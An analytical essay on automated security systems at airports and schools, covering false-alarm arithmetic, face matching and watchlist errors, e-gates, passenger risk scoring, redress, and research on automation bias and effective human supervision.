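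A few weeks later, another alert from the system sent police to Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that students had to move while officers searched the building and found no weapon. The company also faces a complaint from a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025, who alleges that the system was running there but did not identify the gun before the first shot. No court has ruled on that claim.

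Compared with a school, an airport has less reason to send alerts to a manager's phone, because it may have a control room with trained operators on duty at all hours. Its police may also be in the building and know the staff, but if they can reach any gate in two minutes, a correction has to reach them sooner. The confusion at Kenwood involved only one school and one police department. More people might receive an alert in a terminal, where the airport, the airlines, the screening authority and the police all have their own staff and often their own radio channels.

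### Ten false alerts a day

Suppose 100,000 people pass through a terminal every day, and its software raises one false weapon alert for every 10,000 of them. That makes ten false alerts a day, or 3,650 a year. If one person a year shows a real gun and means harm, there are 3,650 false alerts for each real one, even if the software never misses. The assumed rate is also generous, because it counts each passenger once, however many cameras they pass. If each passenger walked past 20 cameras and the rate applied to each camera separately, there would be about 200 false alerts a day.

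If every alert sent armed police directly to a person, they would confront ten innocent people a day. This would probably not last, because officers would soon learn to expect a phone or an umbrella. They would then be doing the control room's job of checking alerts, but armed and in front of the person. They would also be less prepared when an alert was real.

Checking the alerts on a screen costs very little by comparison. Ten alerts at 30 seconds each take five minutes a day, or about 30 hours a year, which costs roughly $1,200 at $40 an hour if the airport already has an operator on duty. If the operator dismisses 99 percent of the false alerts, police respond to about 37 of them a year instead of 3,650. The operator views few images compared with screening every cabin bag, and almost every check spares someone a frightening encounter.

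The main objection is that an operator who has dismissed thousands of false alerts may also dismiss the real one. The risk is serious, because officers at baggage scanners dismiss many true explosives alarms and a single mistake could kill many people. But a control-room operator is watching a live scene and, unlike an officer looking at an X-ray image, can switch to another camera, zoom in or wait a few seconds for the person's hand to move. An operator who is still unsure can keep the camera on the person and tell the police exactly what is uncertain. The airport can also insert staged clips of people with guns among the real alerts, a video version of threat image projection.

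A thirty-second delay matters more once someone has started shooting, so the case for notifying police automatically is stronger for gunshot sensors. A sound sensor's alert also gives a location rather than identifying a person, so officers who hurry to a baggage hall after a loud bang have no particular passenger in mind. If the noise was a metal shutter falling, they may find that out without stopping anyone.

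That advantage disappears if the system also chooses a suspect. According to the Airport Cooperative Research Program, some gunshot sensors can work with video software that tracks a shooter through the building. But nearly everyone close to a bang runs, and a camera cannot easily distinguish a gunman from the people fleeing. The supplier of Charleston's sensors says its system also gets information to passengers quickly. A false warning to a full terminal could cause a stampede, so a public announcement may need a human check even where the message to the police does not.

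### Claims to detect intent

Some systems claim to detect what a person intends as well as what they are doing. Airports tried this with human officers before software. From 2007, the TSA stationed behaviour detection officers at checkpoints to look for signs of stress, fear or deception, such as the way a passenger swallowed or how wide their eyes were. Passengers who showed enough of these signs received additional screening.

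GAO examined the programme in 2013, after the TSA had spent about $900 million on it. It reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and found that people recognise deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. Of the 25 behaviour detection officers it interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective. The share of passengers that officers referred also varied greatly between airports. An earlier government study found that the officers identified high-risk passengers more often than random selection did. But the officers in that study knew which passengers had been picked at random, which may have affected how they treated them.

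The TSA then cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. News articles, opinion pieces, presentations and similar material made up 137 of these. Only three sources offered valid evidence, which covered eight of the signs and left 28 without any. The TSA ended the programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved its officers to ordinary screening.

Software could apply such a list more consistently than officers did, but measuring swallowing precisely doesn't help if swallowing does not indicate an attack. A system trained on officers' past referrals would also learn their mistakes.

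The European Union funded an attempt to automate the task at its land borders. In the iBorderCtrl trial, which cost €4.5 million and ended in 2019, an animated border guard asked travellers questions such as what was in their suitcase, while a webcam recorded their facial expressions. Airport Technology's *Taking Flight with AI*, written while the project was under way, explains that if the software flagged someone as lying, the system collected more biometric data before a human officer reviewed the case. The success rate in early testing was 76 percent, and a project coordinator hoped to raise it to 85 percent.

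Even 85 percent accuracy would have been of little use. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 lies about something serious, and the software is equally accurate for liars and honest people. At 76 percent accuracy, about one in 316 of the people it flags would be lying, and at 85 percent, about one in 177. The officer who reviews these cases knows that the software flagged the traveller but has no better way of telling whether it is right.

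Outsiders have struggled to check how well the system worked. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for documents evaluating it, as The Star's *EU's lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021) reported. The judges gave more weight to commercial interests than to the public's interest in the information, and an appeal failed, according to Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret*.

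The idea has survived in a weaker form. One large US airport told Holden and colleagues that it uses AI daily to find actions that may indicate a car thief, so that staff can act before the theft. The same guidebook warns that the psychology behind detecting deception from brief facial expressions lacks definitive support, and calls for validation before airports use such systems at scale. Suppliers also advertise software that alerts guards to suspicious behaviour, but their examples are often simple events, such as a person walking the wrong way on an escalator or a car stopping in an unusual place.

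Airports should limit these alerts to observable events, such as an abandoned bag or a person in a restricted corridor. The guard who responds can find the bag's owner or ask the person for a badge, which can settle whether the alert was justified. A guard sent to someone who "seems nervous" has nothing to check. The passenger can't prove that they intend no harm, and being questioned will make most people look more nervous. Alerts about intent are therefore less safe to automate, because the guard's visit can't correct a mistaken one.

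### Fences and exit lanes

Automatic action makes most sense where a delay of seconds would defeat its purpose and a mistake does little harm. At the airport's outer fence, an alarm can turn a camera towards the spot, switch on a light and show the picture to the control room without waiting for a person to decide. If a fox set off the alarm, the light goes off again and little harm is done. Automatically asking a patrol to check is also fairly harmless, as long as the patrol does not arrive expecting an armed intruder.

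Frequent false alarms can still cause the cry-wolf effect. One airport told Holden and colleagues that AI helped its perimeter system distinguish people from animals, but only after extensive training, and that dirty camera lenses made the system perform worse. The airport kept manual monitoring in some areas. Another airport limited real-time alerts to a few uses and postponed wider automation until it had more confidence in the alerts. Neither airport had measured costs and benefits, so their caution reflects staff experience more than calculation.

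The strongest case for letting a machine act alone is the exit lane, the corridor through which arriving passengers leave the secure area. Someone who enters it from the public side, usually because they are lost or have gone back for a forgotten coat, could reach the gates without screening. Walking ten metres takes about seven seconds, so an operator who needs ten seconds to notice an alert, look at the picture and press a button will close the doors too late. Doors that close automatically when a sensor detects someone walking the wrong way can stop the person in time.

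Suppose the doors close by mistake ten times a day and each time delay 20 people by half a minute. Passengers then lose 100 minutes a day in total. If an intruder gets through and disappears into the crowd, the airport may have to empty the concourse and screen everyone again. If 3,000 people each lose an hour, the total is 180,000 minutes, as much time as is lost to false closures in nearly five years. On these figures, the doors are worthwhile if they prevent at least one such breach every five years, leaving aside any danger from the intruder.

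The calculation assumes that a closed door only makes people wait, but in a fire it can kill them. Doors on an escape route therefore have to open when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails, and people inside need a way to open them by hand. Opening them should not depend on the software that detects wrong-way movement, because a fault in that software may be the reason they are shut. Open doors also leave the secure area exposed, so the airport needs staff who can go there at once. Letting people out matters more than protecting the secure area, since officers can screen passengers again afterwards.

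Wrong-way movement is also ambiguous. A single person coming in from the public side may be an intruder, but 50 people running in may be fleeing smoke or gunfire in the arrivals hall, even if no fire alarm has sounded. A system that treats everyone moving the wrong way as an intruder would trap the crowd with the danger, so an operator who can see the lane must be able to open the doors immediately.

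The layout of the doors determines how serious an ordinary mistake is. A single set that closes in front of someone only refuses them entry, because they can still turn round and walk out. If a second set closes behind them, they are locked in, which is frightening for anyone and worse for a child separated from a parent or a passenger who needs medication. An airport that uses two sets needs sensors that keep the doors from closing on a person or a wheelchair, a call button that someone answers, and a short time limit after which the doors on the public side open automatically. The system can then stop people without waiting for an officer, but it can't keep them locked in because no officer has come.

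## Face matching, automatic gates and passenger risk scores

Most airport gates, unlike exit-lane doors, require an identity check. A boarding pass is valid only for the person named on it, and the authorities check that name against lists of people they want to search or keep off aircraft. Face-matching software now does many of these identity checks. Other programs use booking data to sort passengers, often before they leave home. Both kinds of software can delay a passenger without an officer deciding to do so.

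### Three kinds of face matching

The software converts a photograph of a face into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares two faces by calculating a similarity score for their templates, and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold.

One-to-one matching compares the passenger's face with the photograph on their own document. One-to-many matching compares it with a gallery, a stored set of photographs of enrolled travellers expected at the airport that day, and so identifies the passenger without a document. A watchlist search is also one-to-many, but the stored faces belong to wanted people, and nearly every passenger should match none of them.

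| Comparison | Effect of a false match | Effect of a missed match |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one: face against document | An impostor passes with someone else's document | The rightful holder has to see an officer |
| One-to-many: face against enrolled travellers | Someone passes under another traveller's name | An enrolled traveller has to show a document |
| Watchlist: face against wanted people | An innocent person is stopped | A wanted person walks on |

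Engineers call a false match a false positive in all three cases, which can be confusing. A false positive at a baggage scanner delays a harmless passenger, but at a document check it can let an impostor through, which is the equivalent of missing a bomb. Raising the match threshold makes more honest travellers fail the document check, but fewer are stopped because they resemble someone on a watchlist.

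The length of the list matters too. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is f, and the gallery holds N people, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^N, or roughly Nf when f is very small.

With f at 0.001 percent, searching a gallery of 300 people raises the chance of a false match to about 0.3 percent. The chance grows with the size of the gallery, so it is much safer to search a gallery of one day's enrolled travellers than one of every passport holder in the country.

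### What the Oversight Board found

In May 2025, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, published the fullest public account of the TSA's face matching. At the time, the TSA had one-to-one devices at more than 250 airports. When a match failed, an officer checked the passenger's identity by hand.

| | False matches | Missed matches |
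|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 0.001% or less | Below 1% |
| One-to-many | 0.3% | 0.07% to 4.4% |

The Washington Times (2025) reported that one-to-many matching was still on trial at ten airports. *TSA's face scan is two programs* (Van der Velde, 2026) reports that Touchless ID, the opt-in programme that uses this matching, was at 65 airports in November 2026, and that the ordinary checkpoint cameras were at hundreds.

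Even a low error rate can lead to many manual checks. At an airport with 50,000 passengers a day, a missed-match rate of 1 percent sends 500 people to a manual check. If 10,000 of those passengers used Touchless ID, between 7 and 440 of them would still have to show a document, depending on where the system's error rate fell within the reported range.

The report has no figures on how many impostors the devices have caught, so the security benefit remains unknown. The false match rate doesn't measure it, because such rates usually come from comparing random pairs of people, and someone travelling on another person's passport is likely to look at least a little like its owner. Beth Williams, the only member left on the Board at the time, urged the TSA to study whether it could add terrorist watchlist data to its face checks. With a watchlist, false matches could stop travellers who aren't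 on it as well as let impostors through, and the two uses need different thresholds.

### Can an officer do better?

The Board's staff also concluded that good face-matching systems can outperform trained people under checkpoint conditions. Experiments with professionals make this plausible. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had Australian passport officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6 percent of the genuine ones.

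This changes what human review is good for. Suppose the software passes a share a of impostors, and an officer who checks everyone it rejects passes a share b of the impostors among them. The share of impostors who get through is then

a + (1 − a)b.

Having an officer review the passengers the software rejects can only increase the share of impostors who get through. Suppose the software passes 1 percent of impostors (a), a thousand times the Board's figure, to allow for impostors who look like the passport's owner, and the officer wrongly clears 14 percent of those it rejects (b). Then about 15 impostors in 100 would get through, compared with 1 in 100 with the software alone. The officer is there to help the honest passengers, 500 of whom the software wrongly rejects each day. An officer who errs 6 percent of the time would clear 470 of them, who would otherwise be stuck.

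Nobody would run an airport that way, so the manual check has to stay, but the officer should do more than look at the same photograph again. The simplest improvement is to take another picture first, since bad light or a turned head causes some failures. The officer can then examine the document, ask for another one and listen to the passenger's explanation. A woman whose face has changed after surgery may never match her passport, but she may be carrying a driving licence and a letter from the hospital. This extra evidence, which the software doesn't have, is the best reason to expect officers to do better at work than in tests with photographs alone.

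Having officers also confirm every successful match would be a poor use of their time. If 5 of the 50,000 daily passengers were impostors, far more than any evidence shows, the software would pass one about every 20 days. To look for that person, officers would have to compare some 49,500 faces a day, and at the error rate in the Australian test they would wrongly question nearly 3,000 passengers daily. Officers who know how rare impostors are would probably question fewer people but miss more impostors. These estimates leave out how much the software's result influences the officer, which is a separate problem for the design of supervision.

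### Unequal errors

The best-known evidence on demographic differences comes from the US standards agency NIST. In 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs for the third part of its *Face Recognition Vendor Test*. Many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches in some groups as in others. In comparisons of travellers' photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs is part of the cause. Women had more false matches than men, and children and the elderly had more than other adults. Missed matches varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

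Algorithms have improved since, and the 2019 test already included some that showed almost no difference between groups in one-to-many searches. An airport therefore needs test results for the version of the algorithm it has installed, at the threshold it uses.

Who is harmed by a difference in error rates between groups depends on the kind of matching. A high false match rate for elderly women at the document check makes it easier for one elderly woman to travel as another, but it doesn't inconvenience those using their own passports. On a watchlist, it means that innocent elderly women are stopped more often. Missed matches let listed people through on a watchlist, but at the document check they burden honest travellers. An airport that wants to treat passengers equally at the document check should therefore look first at who gets sent to an officer, even though the differences in false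 matches are larger.

In watchlist searches, false matches can affect some groups much more than others. Suppose an airport compares 50,000 passengers a day with a list of 1,000 wanted people, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. By the formula above, about one passenger in 1,000 would be falsely matched, which is 50 innocent people a day. If one wanted person came through each month and the software recognised nine in ten of them, only about one alert in 1,700 would be correct. In a group with a false match rate ten times higher, about one person in 100 would be wrongly stopped.

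Software can produce far fewer false alerts than this. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned by its street cameras in the year to September 2025. At that rate, the same airport would have about one false alert a week. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a racial difference in error rates, but enough to justify looking for one. A strict threshold also makes the software miss more wanted people, and the police can't count those who walked past. Having an officer compare the two photographs before anyone approaches the passenger adds almost no work at either rate of false alerts.

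### Gates that open without an officer

Border e-gates are the oldest of these systems that most travellers have used. The traveller places a passport on a reader, and the gate checks the document's chip, compares the traveller's face with the photograph stored there and looks up the passport in the border authority's databases. An officer at a nearby console watches the row of gates. If all the checks pass, the gate opens. Otherwise it stays shut and the traveller goes to a staffed desk, which delays them by a few minutes if there are enough desks. On the evening of 7 May 2024, a network fault shut e-gates across the United Kingdom, and passengers queued for hours because the airports no longer had the staff to check everybody by hand.

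The TSA began testing its own gates in 2026, first in eight PreCheck lanes at Charlotte. Passengers insert a driving licence or place a passport or phone on a reader, and a camera takes their picture, according to Charlotte Douglas International Airport's *e-Gates Equal = Faster Security*. ABC News' *New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time* (2026) reported that Los Angeles and Washington Reagan also had the gates by June. Cudahy's *TSA brings its new 'e-gates' to Newark* (2026) reported that Newark got them in September, but only for United Airlines passengers enrolled in Touchless ID.

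The gates save only about three seconds per passenger, so their main benefit is freeing officers for other work. The TSA told ABC News that it moves officers from the ID desks to other parts of the checkpoint. If officers spent ten seconds on each of 50,000 passengers a day, the checks would take nearly 140 hours. If they only had to check 500 failed matches, at a minute each, the work would take a little over 8 hours.

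Axios' *Self-service TSA ID checks underway at Charlotte airport* (2026) lists three checks besides the face match that can keep the gate shut: the boarding pass, PreCheck membership and the validity of the ID. If the face match fails for 1 percent of passengers and each of the other checks fails independently for 0.5 percent, the gate refuses about 2.5 percent, or about 1,240 people a day. In an hour when a tenth of the day's passengers arrive, it refuses 124, enough to keep two officers constantly busy. The officers also need to know which check failed, because comparing faces won't help a passenger whose PreCheck membership has expired.

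For now, it seems easy for passengers in Charlotte to reach a person. In *I just tried the TSA's new e-gates* (2026), Cudahy described going through the gates about half a dozen times, never needing more than a few seconds, and seeing officers nearby to help. The officers also make sure that only cleared passengers get past, as Cudahy reported in *TSA trials new security 'e-gates' at major East Coast airport* (2026). But a trial, when staff are giving the gates extra attention, is the most favourable time to judge them. The better test will be whether passengers can still reach a person easily once managers are used to the saving and a lane has one attendant instead of three.

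The private company Clear runs similar gates at dozens of US airports, where paying members can prove their identity in under five seconds and go to physical screening without stopping at the TSA's desk, according to Houston Airports' *New eGate technology speeds screening for travelers at IAH and HOU* (2025). If the gate rejects a member, they may first meet a Clear employee, who can help them try again. The member should still be able to go to a TSA officer, who can accept a document that Clear's system can't read.

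The next step may be to remove the gate. US Customs and Border Protection wants cameras at 38 airport terminals that recognise members of Global Entry, its fast-track programme for arriving travellers, as they walk past. Members currently have to stop and line up with a camera (Kimery, 2026, *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals*). A closed gate stops a traveller whose match fails and makes it obvious to them that something has gone wrong. Without a gate, an officer has to notice the failed match and approach the right person in a moving crowd.

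### Self-service screening

Identity gates don't search for weapons, but self-service screening automates part of that search. TSA (2025) describes two versions. In the first, passengers use linked machines at their own pace "with little or no interaction with an officer". The second is built like a small cabinet and was in early laboratory tests at the time. The agency tried self-service screening with PreCheck passengers in Las Vegas from March 2024. A screen gave instructions, and an officer was available by video.

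A passenger who sets off the body scanner in such a lane can often solve the problem alone. The screen shows where the alarm is, and the passenger takes a forgotten phone out of a pocket and is scanned again. This spares many people a pat-down and reduces security little if the second scan is as thorough as the first. But someone with a prosthesis will set off the scanner again, and repeated instructions to empty their pockets are worse than an officer who understands at once. After a second alarm, the lane should call an officer without waiting for the passenger to ask. Repeated alarms also most deserve an officer's attention for security reasons.

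A video link is enough for a passenger who is confused by the instructions, but not for one who needs a search, and it may be useless to someone who is deaf or doesn't speak the officer's language. TSA is also exploring having officers at one airport review X-ray images from another. This has the same limit, because a remote officer can judge the image but someone at the checkpoint still has to open the bag.

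The United States confirms in its working paper for ICAO that the TSA is piloting self-service screening and kiosks, and describes human expertise as essential for "handling exceptions". The exceptions are the passengers who most need a person, so an airport should measure how long they wait and report it separately. If 98 passengers in 100 each save three seconds and the other two each wait an extra five minutes, the average passenger loses about three seconds.

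### Choosing a person instead

US passengers can decline the face scan, almost certainly without major repercussions, and have an officer check their document by eye instead, according to Miller's *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (2026). Few passengers may know this. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, collected 420 reports from travellers at 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (University of Oxford, 2025) states that 99 percent of these travellers had received no spoken notice that they could opt out, and half did not report seeing a sign. Many of those who opted out described bad treatment by officers.

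These travellers chose to send in reports, and people with a complaint had more reason to write, so they don't represent passengers in general. But it would be hard to collect 420 reports with so few exceptions if officers routinely told people about the choice. Van der Velde points out that a travel guide had attributed the figure to the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, which would have made it an official admission.

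The right to opt out matters more when an automatic gate replaces the officer's desk. A passenger at a staffed desk can say no to the officer, but at a gate they have to find out before joining the queue that another lane exists, and that lane may be much slower.

### Watchlists and risk scores

Software usually checks passengers' names long before they reach a camera. For flights in the United States, the TSA does this through a programme called Secure Flight. Airlines send it each passenger's full name, date of birth and sex, usually from three days before departure. The software compares these details with government watchlists, and analysts examine the close matches. The TSA then tells the airline to print an ordinary boarding pass, print one marked for extra screening, or print none.

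Risk scoring, by contrast, is used to find passengers who are on no list. Its main input is the passenger name record, the airline's booking file, which includes the route, dates, payment details, contact details and travelling companions. Software compares the file with patterns that analysts have drawn from earlier cases. According to the Department of Homeland Security's privacy assessments, the border agency's Automated Targeting System reports which lists and rules a traveller matched, rather than giving the traveller a numerical score. An analyst can examine and question a list of matched rules more easily than a number.

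The officer at the checkpoint usually sees much less. The boarding pass or the screen shows that a passenger needs extra screening, and only the analysts know why. This secrecy is defensible, since rules that everyone knows would soon stop working. But an officer who doesn't know why the system selected someone can't tell whether the reason still applies, and can only carry out the search. At the checkpoint, selection therefore works like automatic referral for bags, and any useful human review has to happen earlier.

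Published figures suggest that such a review removes many errors. According to the European Commission's review of the EU's passenger-data law, automated processing flagged 0.59 percent of passengers in 2019, and after checking these matches, staff passed on 0.11 percent of all passengers to the police and other authorities. In every 100,000 passengers, that is 590 matches, of which staff discarded about 480. The EU's Court of Justice cited a similar share when it later ruled on the law. In the United States, GAO reported in 2006, before Secure Flight existed, that about half of the tens of thousands of possible matches referred to the government's watchlist centre were cases of mistaken identity.

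These analysts have an advantage over an officer looking at an unidentified block outlined in an X-ray image. They can check evidence that the software didn't use, such as a passport number, an old address or another agency's file. They also have hours or days to do this, and the passenger needn't notice. Some of the matches they discard may be correct, but neither set of figures shows how many.

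Errors in risk rules are harder to count, because a rule doesn't identify anyone. If officers search a selected passenger and find nothing, the rule may be worthless, or people with such bookings may still be slightly more likely to be dangerous. Homeland Security ended one such programme, Quiet Skies, in June 2025, stating that it had cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped a single attack. Attacks are so rare that even an excellent programme might not encounter one in ten years, so the lack of stopped attacks is weak evidence that Quiet Skies didn't work. A better test would be to search some passengers at random and compare how often officers find banned objects on them and on selected passengers. This would still measure how well the rules pick out people carrying knives or drugs better than how well they pick out terrorists.

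### How a wrongly flagged traveller gets off the list

In 2004, airline staff repeatedly stopped Senator Edward Kennedy because his name resembled an alias on a watchlist. His staff needed about three weeks of calls to resolve the problem, and most travellers have no staff to make such calls. Travellers can now apply to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, run by Homeland Security. If a similar name caused the problem, the department issues a redress number, which the traveller enters with each booking so that Secure Flight can distinguish the two people. The department states that about 98 percent of applicants have no connection to the terrorist watchlist. Canada introduced a similar number in 2020, after a campaign by parents whose small children's names kept matching entries on its no-fly list.

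The number helps when the system confuses two people. It doesn't help someone whose actual travel triggers a risk rule, since the data are accurate and the rule will select them again. It also doesn't help someone who was put on a list by mistake. In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, because she was on the no-fly list. An FBI agent had put her there by filling in a form incorrectly. The software had matched the right person, and nobody at the airport could have known that the entry was a mistake. She learned the reason only through a lawsuit that lasted eight years.

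The department doesn't tell most applicants whether they were ever on a list. Since 2015, US citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding have been able to find out whether they are on the no-fly list, and they sometimes receive a summary of the unclassified reasons. Foreign travellers like Ibrahim don't have that right, and neither do people whom the system sends to extra screening on every flight but who have never been refused boarding.

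## What effective human supervision requires

People were involved at every step when police handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, but nobody at the airport could have caught the mistake in her no-fly listing. Human involvement helps a passenger only if someone can notice that the system is wrong and do something about it.

### Confirming, reviewing and overseeing

Holden and colleagues distinguish a human in the loop, who checks individual outputs, from human oversight, which covers the whole life of a system. Oversight includes whatever makes those checks possible: clear limits on what an operator may decide, a set route for escalating problems, and accountability tied to measured results and audit logs. An airport can have one without the other. Officers may study every alarmed image carefully while nobody notices that a software update has halved the number of alarms, or managers may keep excellent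 records while officers spend only two seconds on each review.

An officer who merely confirms the software's decisions is not supervising the software. The procedure requires the officer's click, but the result would be the same without it. It is hard to tell by watching whether officers are reviewing or just confirming, because either way they mostly agree with software that is mostly right. The difference appears only when the software is wrong, and an airport may not learn of those cases. It therefore has to plant some errors, for instance by showing officers a stored image of a knife after removing the frame the software drew around it.

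To do more than confirm the machine's result, an officer needs other evidence. An X-ray image provides it for a suspected pistol but provides little for a block of organic material, and a body scanner's outline provides none. The officer also needs time to examine the evidence and the skill to interpret it, which includes knowing what the software tends to get wrong. The officer must have the authority to overrule the machine, and that decision has to take effect. The safety staff at Kenwood High School had the authority to cancel the gun alert, but their cancellation did not stop the police.

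An officer's authority to overrule the machine is of little use if using it risks a penalty. Following a false alarm leads to a bag search that everyone soon forgets, but dismissing a true alarm may end the officer's career. An officer who misses a knife that the software also missed can blame the software. Even an officer who is fairly sure that the machine is wrong therefore has a personal reason to go along with it. Managers make this worse if they ask officers to explain every disagreement with the machine but never an agreement. It is fairer to judge a single decision by what the officer could see at the time, and the officer's ability over many cases.

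### How often reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Some of the clearest experiments on it use face matching. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed one person or two. Some saw only the photographs. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels contained no useful information.

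The labels still changed people's answers. When the photographs showed two different people, volunteers wrongly called them the same person 25 percent of the time under a "same" label and 17 percent under a "different" label. The labels shifted the volunteers' criterion, meaning how alike two faces had to look to count as a match, but did not measurably change their ability to tell faces apart. Labels attributed to a human had the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement. Asking a second officer to check a colleague's verdict may therefore cause a similar bias. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the influence was stronger when the faces were masked, which left people with less evidence of their own.

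At a real checkpoint, the software is usually right. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, reproduced this with a simulated system that was correct 92.3 percent of the time, and told their 129 participants so. Participants viewed each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw the system's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 65 to 79 percent, but they would have reached 92.3 percent by following the system every time.

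Participants also struggled to tell the system's good advice from its bad. They switched to its answer on 16 percent of the pairs it got right and 18 percent of the pairs it got wrong. The experiment made this task unusually hard because the faces disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants couldn't look again. Each participant also saw only six system errors, all on difficult pairs. Officers who can take a second look should do better. But a longer first look helped surprisingly little, raising final accuracy from 77.6 percent with two seconds to 79.8 percent with ten.

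The way a system presents its result also affects people's judgements. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) describes two experiments in which one in ten pairs of faces showed different people. In one experiment, participants saw the system's similarity score, and in the other they saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both forms improved people's ability to tell faces apart by about the same amount, but seeing only the verdict also made people more inclined to call any pair a match. Those who saw scores changed their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold, which is sensible because errors are more likely there.

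This is a reason, though not a decisive one, to show officers how close a case was. The system in these experiments made no errors, so the experiments could not test whether scores help people catch errors. Officers would also need to learn not to read a score as the chance of a real threat. The same paper cites earlier evidence that people tend to misjudge the same faces as the software. If so, reviewers are weakest on the cases where the airport needs them.

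*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), examines accidents, including some involving two American air-defence systems that work in much the same way. The US Army taught the crews of its Patriot system to react quickly and trust the machine. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a crew member had confirmed the wrong identification. The US Navy taught the crews of its AEGIS system to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988 AEGIS correctly identified a climbing airliner, but the crew of the USS Vincennes, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. These cases show that trained crews can accept a system's wrong identification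 or act against a correct one, but they don't show how often either happens.

Training may help people trust algorithms neither too much nor too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets had learned about AI and high-stakes decisions, but they also differed from the public in motivation and had been selected by the academy. The experiment cannot separate these possible causes, so it gives only modest support for similar training at airports.

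### Two faults with different remedies

An officer who relies too much on the software can search a harmless bag because the software marked something in it, or miss a knife because it marked nothing. Officers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore an output that deserves attention, as they do when many false alarms have taught them to expect another.

If a manager tells officers to be more sceptical, they will accept fewer of the software's wrong verdicts but reject more of its correct ones. Telling them to trust the software has the opposite effect. Such instructions change how readily officers accept a verdict, but officers need more evidence or more skill to get better at telling a good verdict from a bad one. Before choosing a remedy, an airport therefore has to find out whether its officers trust the software too much or too little, or have trouble telling good verdicts from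 bad.

| | Following too much | Ignoring |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in planted cases | Officers miss threats that the software has not marked, or accept false alarms they could have recognised | Officers dismiss true alarms |
| Likely causes | Software that is nearly always right, hurry, little evidence of one's own | Many false alarms, no feedback about the true ones |
| Remedies | Judging before seeing the verdict, practice on the software's known mistakes | Fewer false alarms, feedback on true alarms, automatic referral |

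The first likely cause is the software's consistent accuracy. Earlier research cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Officers may therefore become less likely to catch the remaining errors as a manufacturer improves its software.

One remedy is to have officers judge each image before they see the software's result. Participants in Hua's experiment did this but were still less accurate than the system, so letting people revise their answers afterwards is not enough. The airport can instead keep the two judgements separate and combine them by a fixed rule, such as searching every bag that either the officer or the software rejects. If the software misses 10 percent of knives and an officer working independently misses 30 percent, both miss only 3 percent. However, the airport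 would search more bags, including 14.5 percent of harmless ones if the false alarm rates were 5 percent for the software and 10 percent for the officer. The gain also shrinks if the two tend to miss the same knives. Officers would still have to view every image, so the airport would lose the labour that the software might have saved.

### Attention and practice

European rules limit continuous viewing of X-ray images to 20 minutes, after which an officer takes a ten-minute break or moves to another task. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), the limit probably comes from laboratory studies in which people watched a display for simple, occasional signals and began to miss more of them after 15 to 20 minutes. Officers at a baggage scanner, however, have to make a decision about every image.

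Buser and three colleagues tested longer sessions. In a laboratory, 71 officers viewed images for an hour, some with breaks and some without. Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, though officers without breaks reported more distress. The team then ran a four-month trial at an international airport, where 22 officers in a room away from the checkpoint could view images for up to an hour and stop whenever they felt tired. They stopped after 35 minutes on average. Their hit rate on projected threats fell during a session only when they viewed many images a minute. They also became faster and rejected fewer bags as the session went on.

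The trial is biased because tired officers could leave, and those who remained probably felt fresher. It supports Buser's suggestion that officers could continue for 30 to 40 minutes if they wish, at least in a quiet room, but not compulsory 40-minute sessions beside a noisy queue. Differences between officers explained about 10 percent of the variation in detection, while session length, workload, time of day and the date together explained about 2 percent, so choosing and training officers well probably matters more than the exact limit on session length.

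Airports want longer sessions partly because officers lose time walking between remote rooms and the checkpoint. The rooms are quieter, but an officer there cannot point to the suspicious part of a bag or ask a colleague to turn it over. The room needs a direct link to each lane so that the person who opens the bag knows where to look and why.

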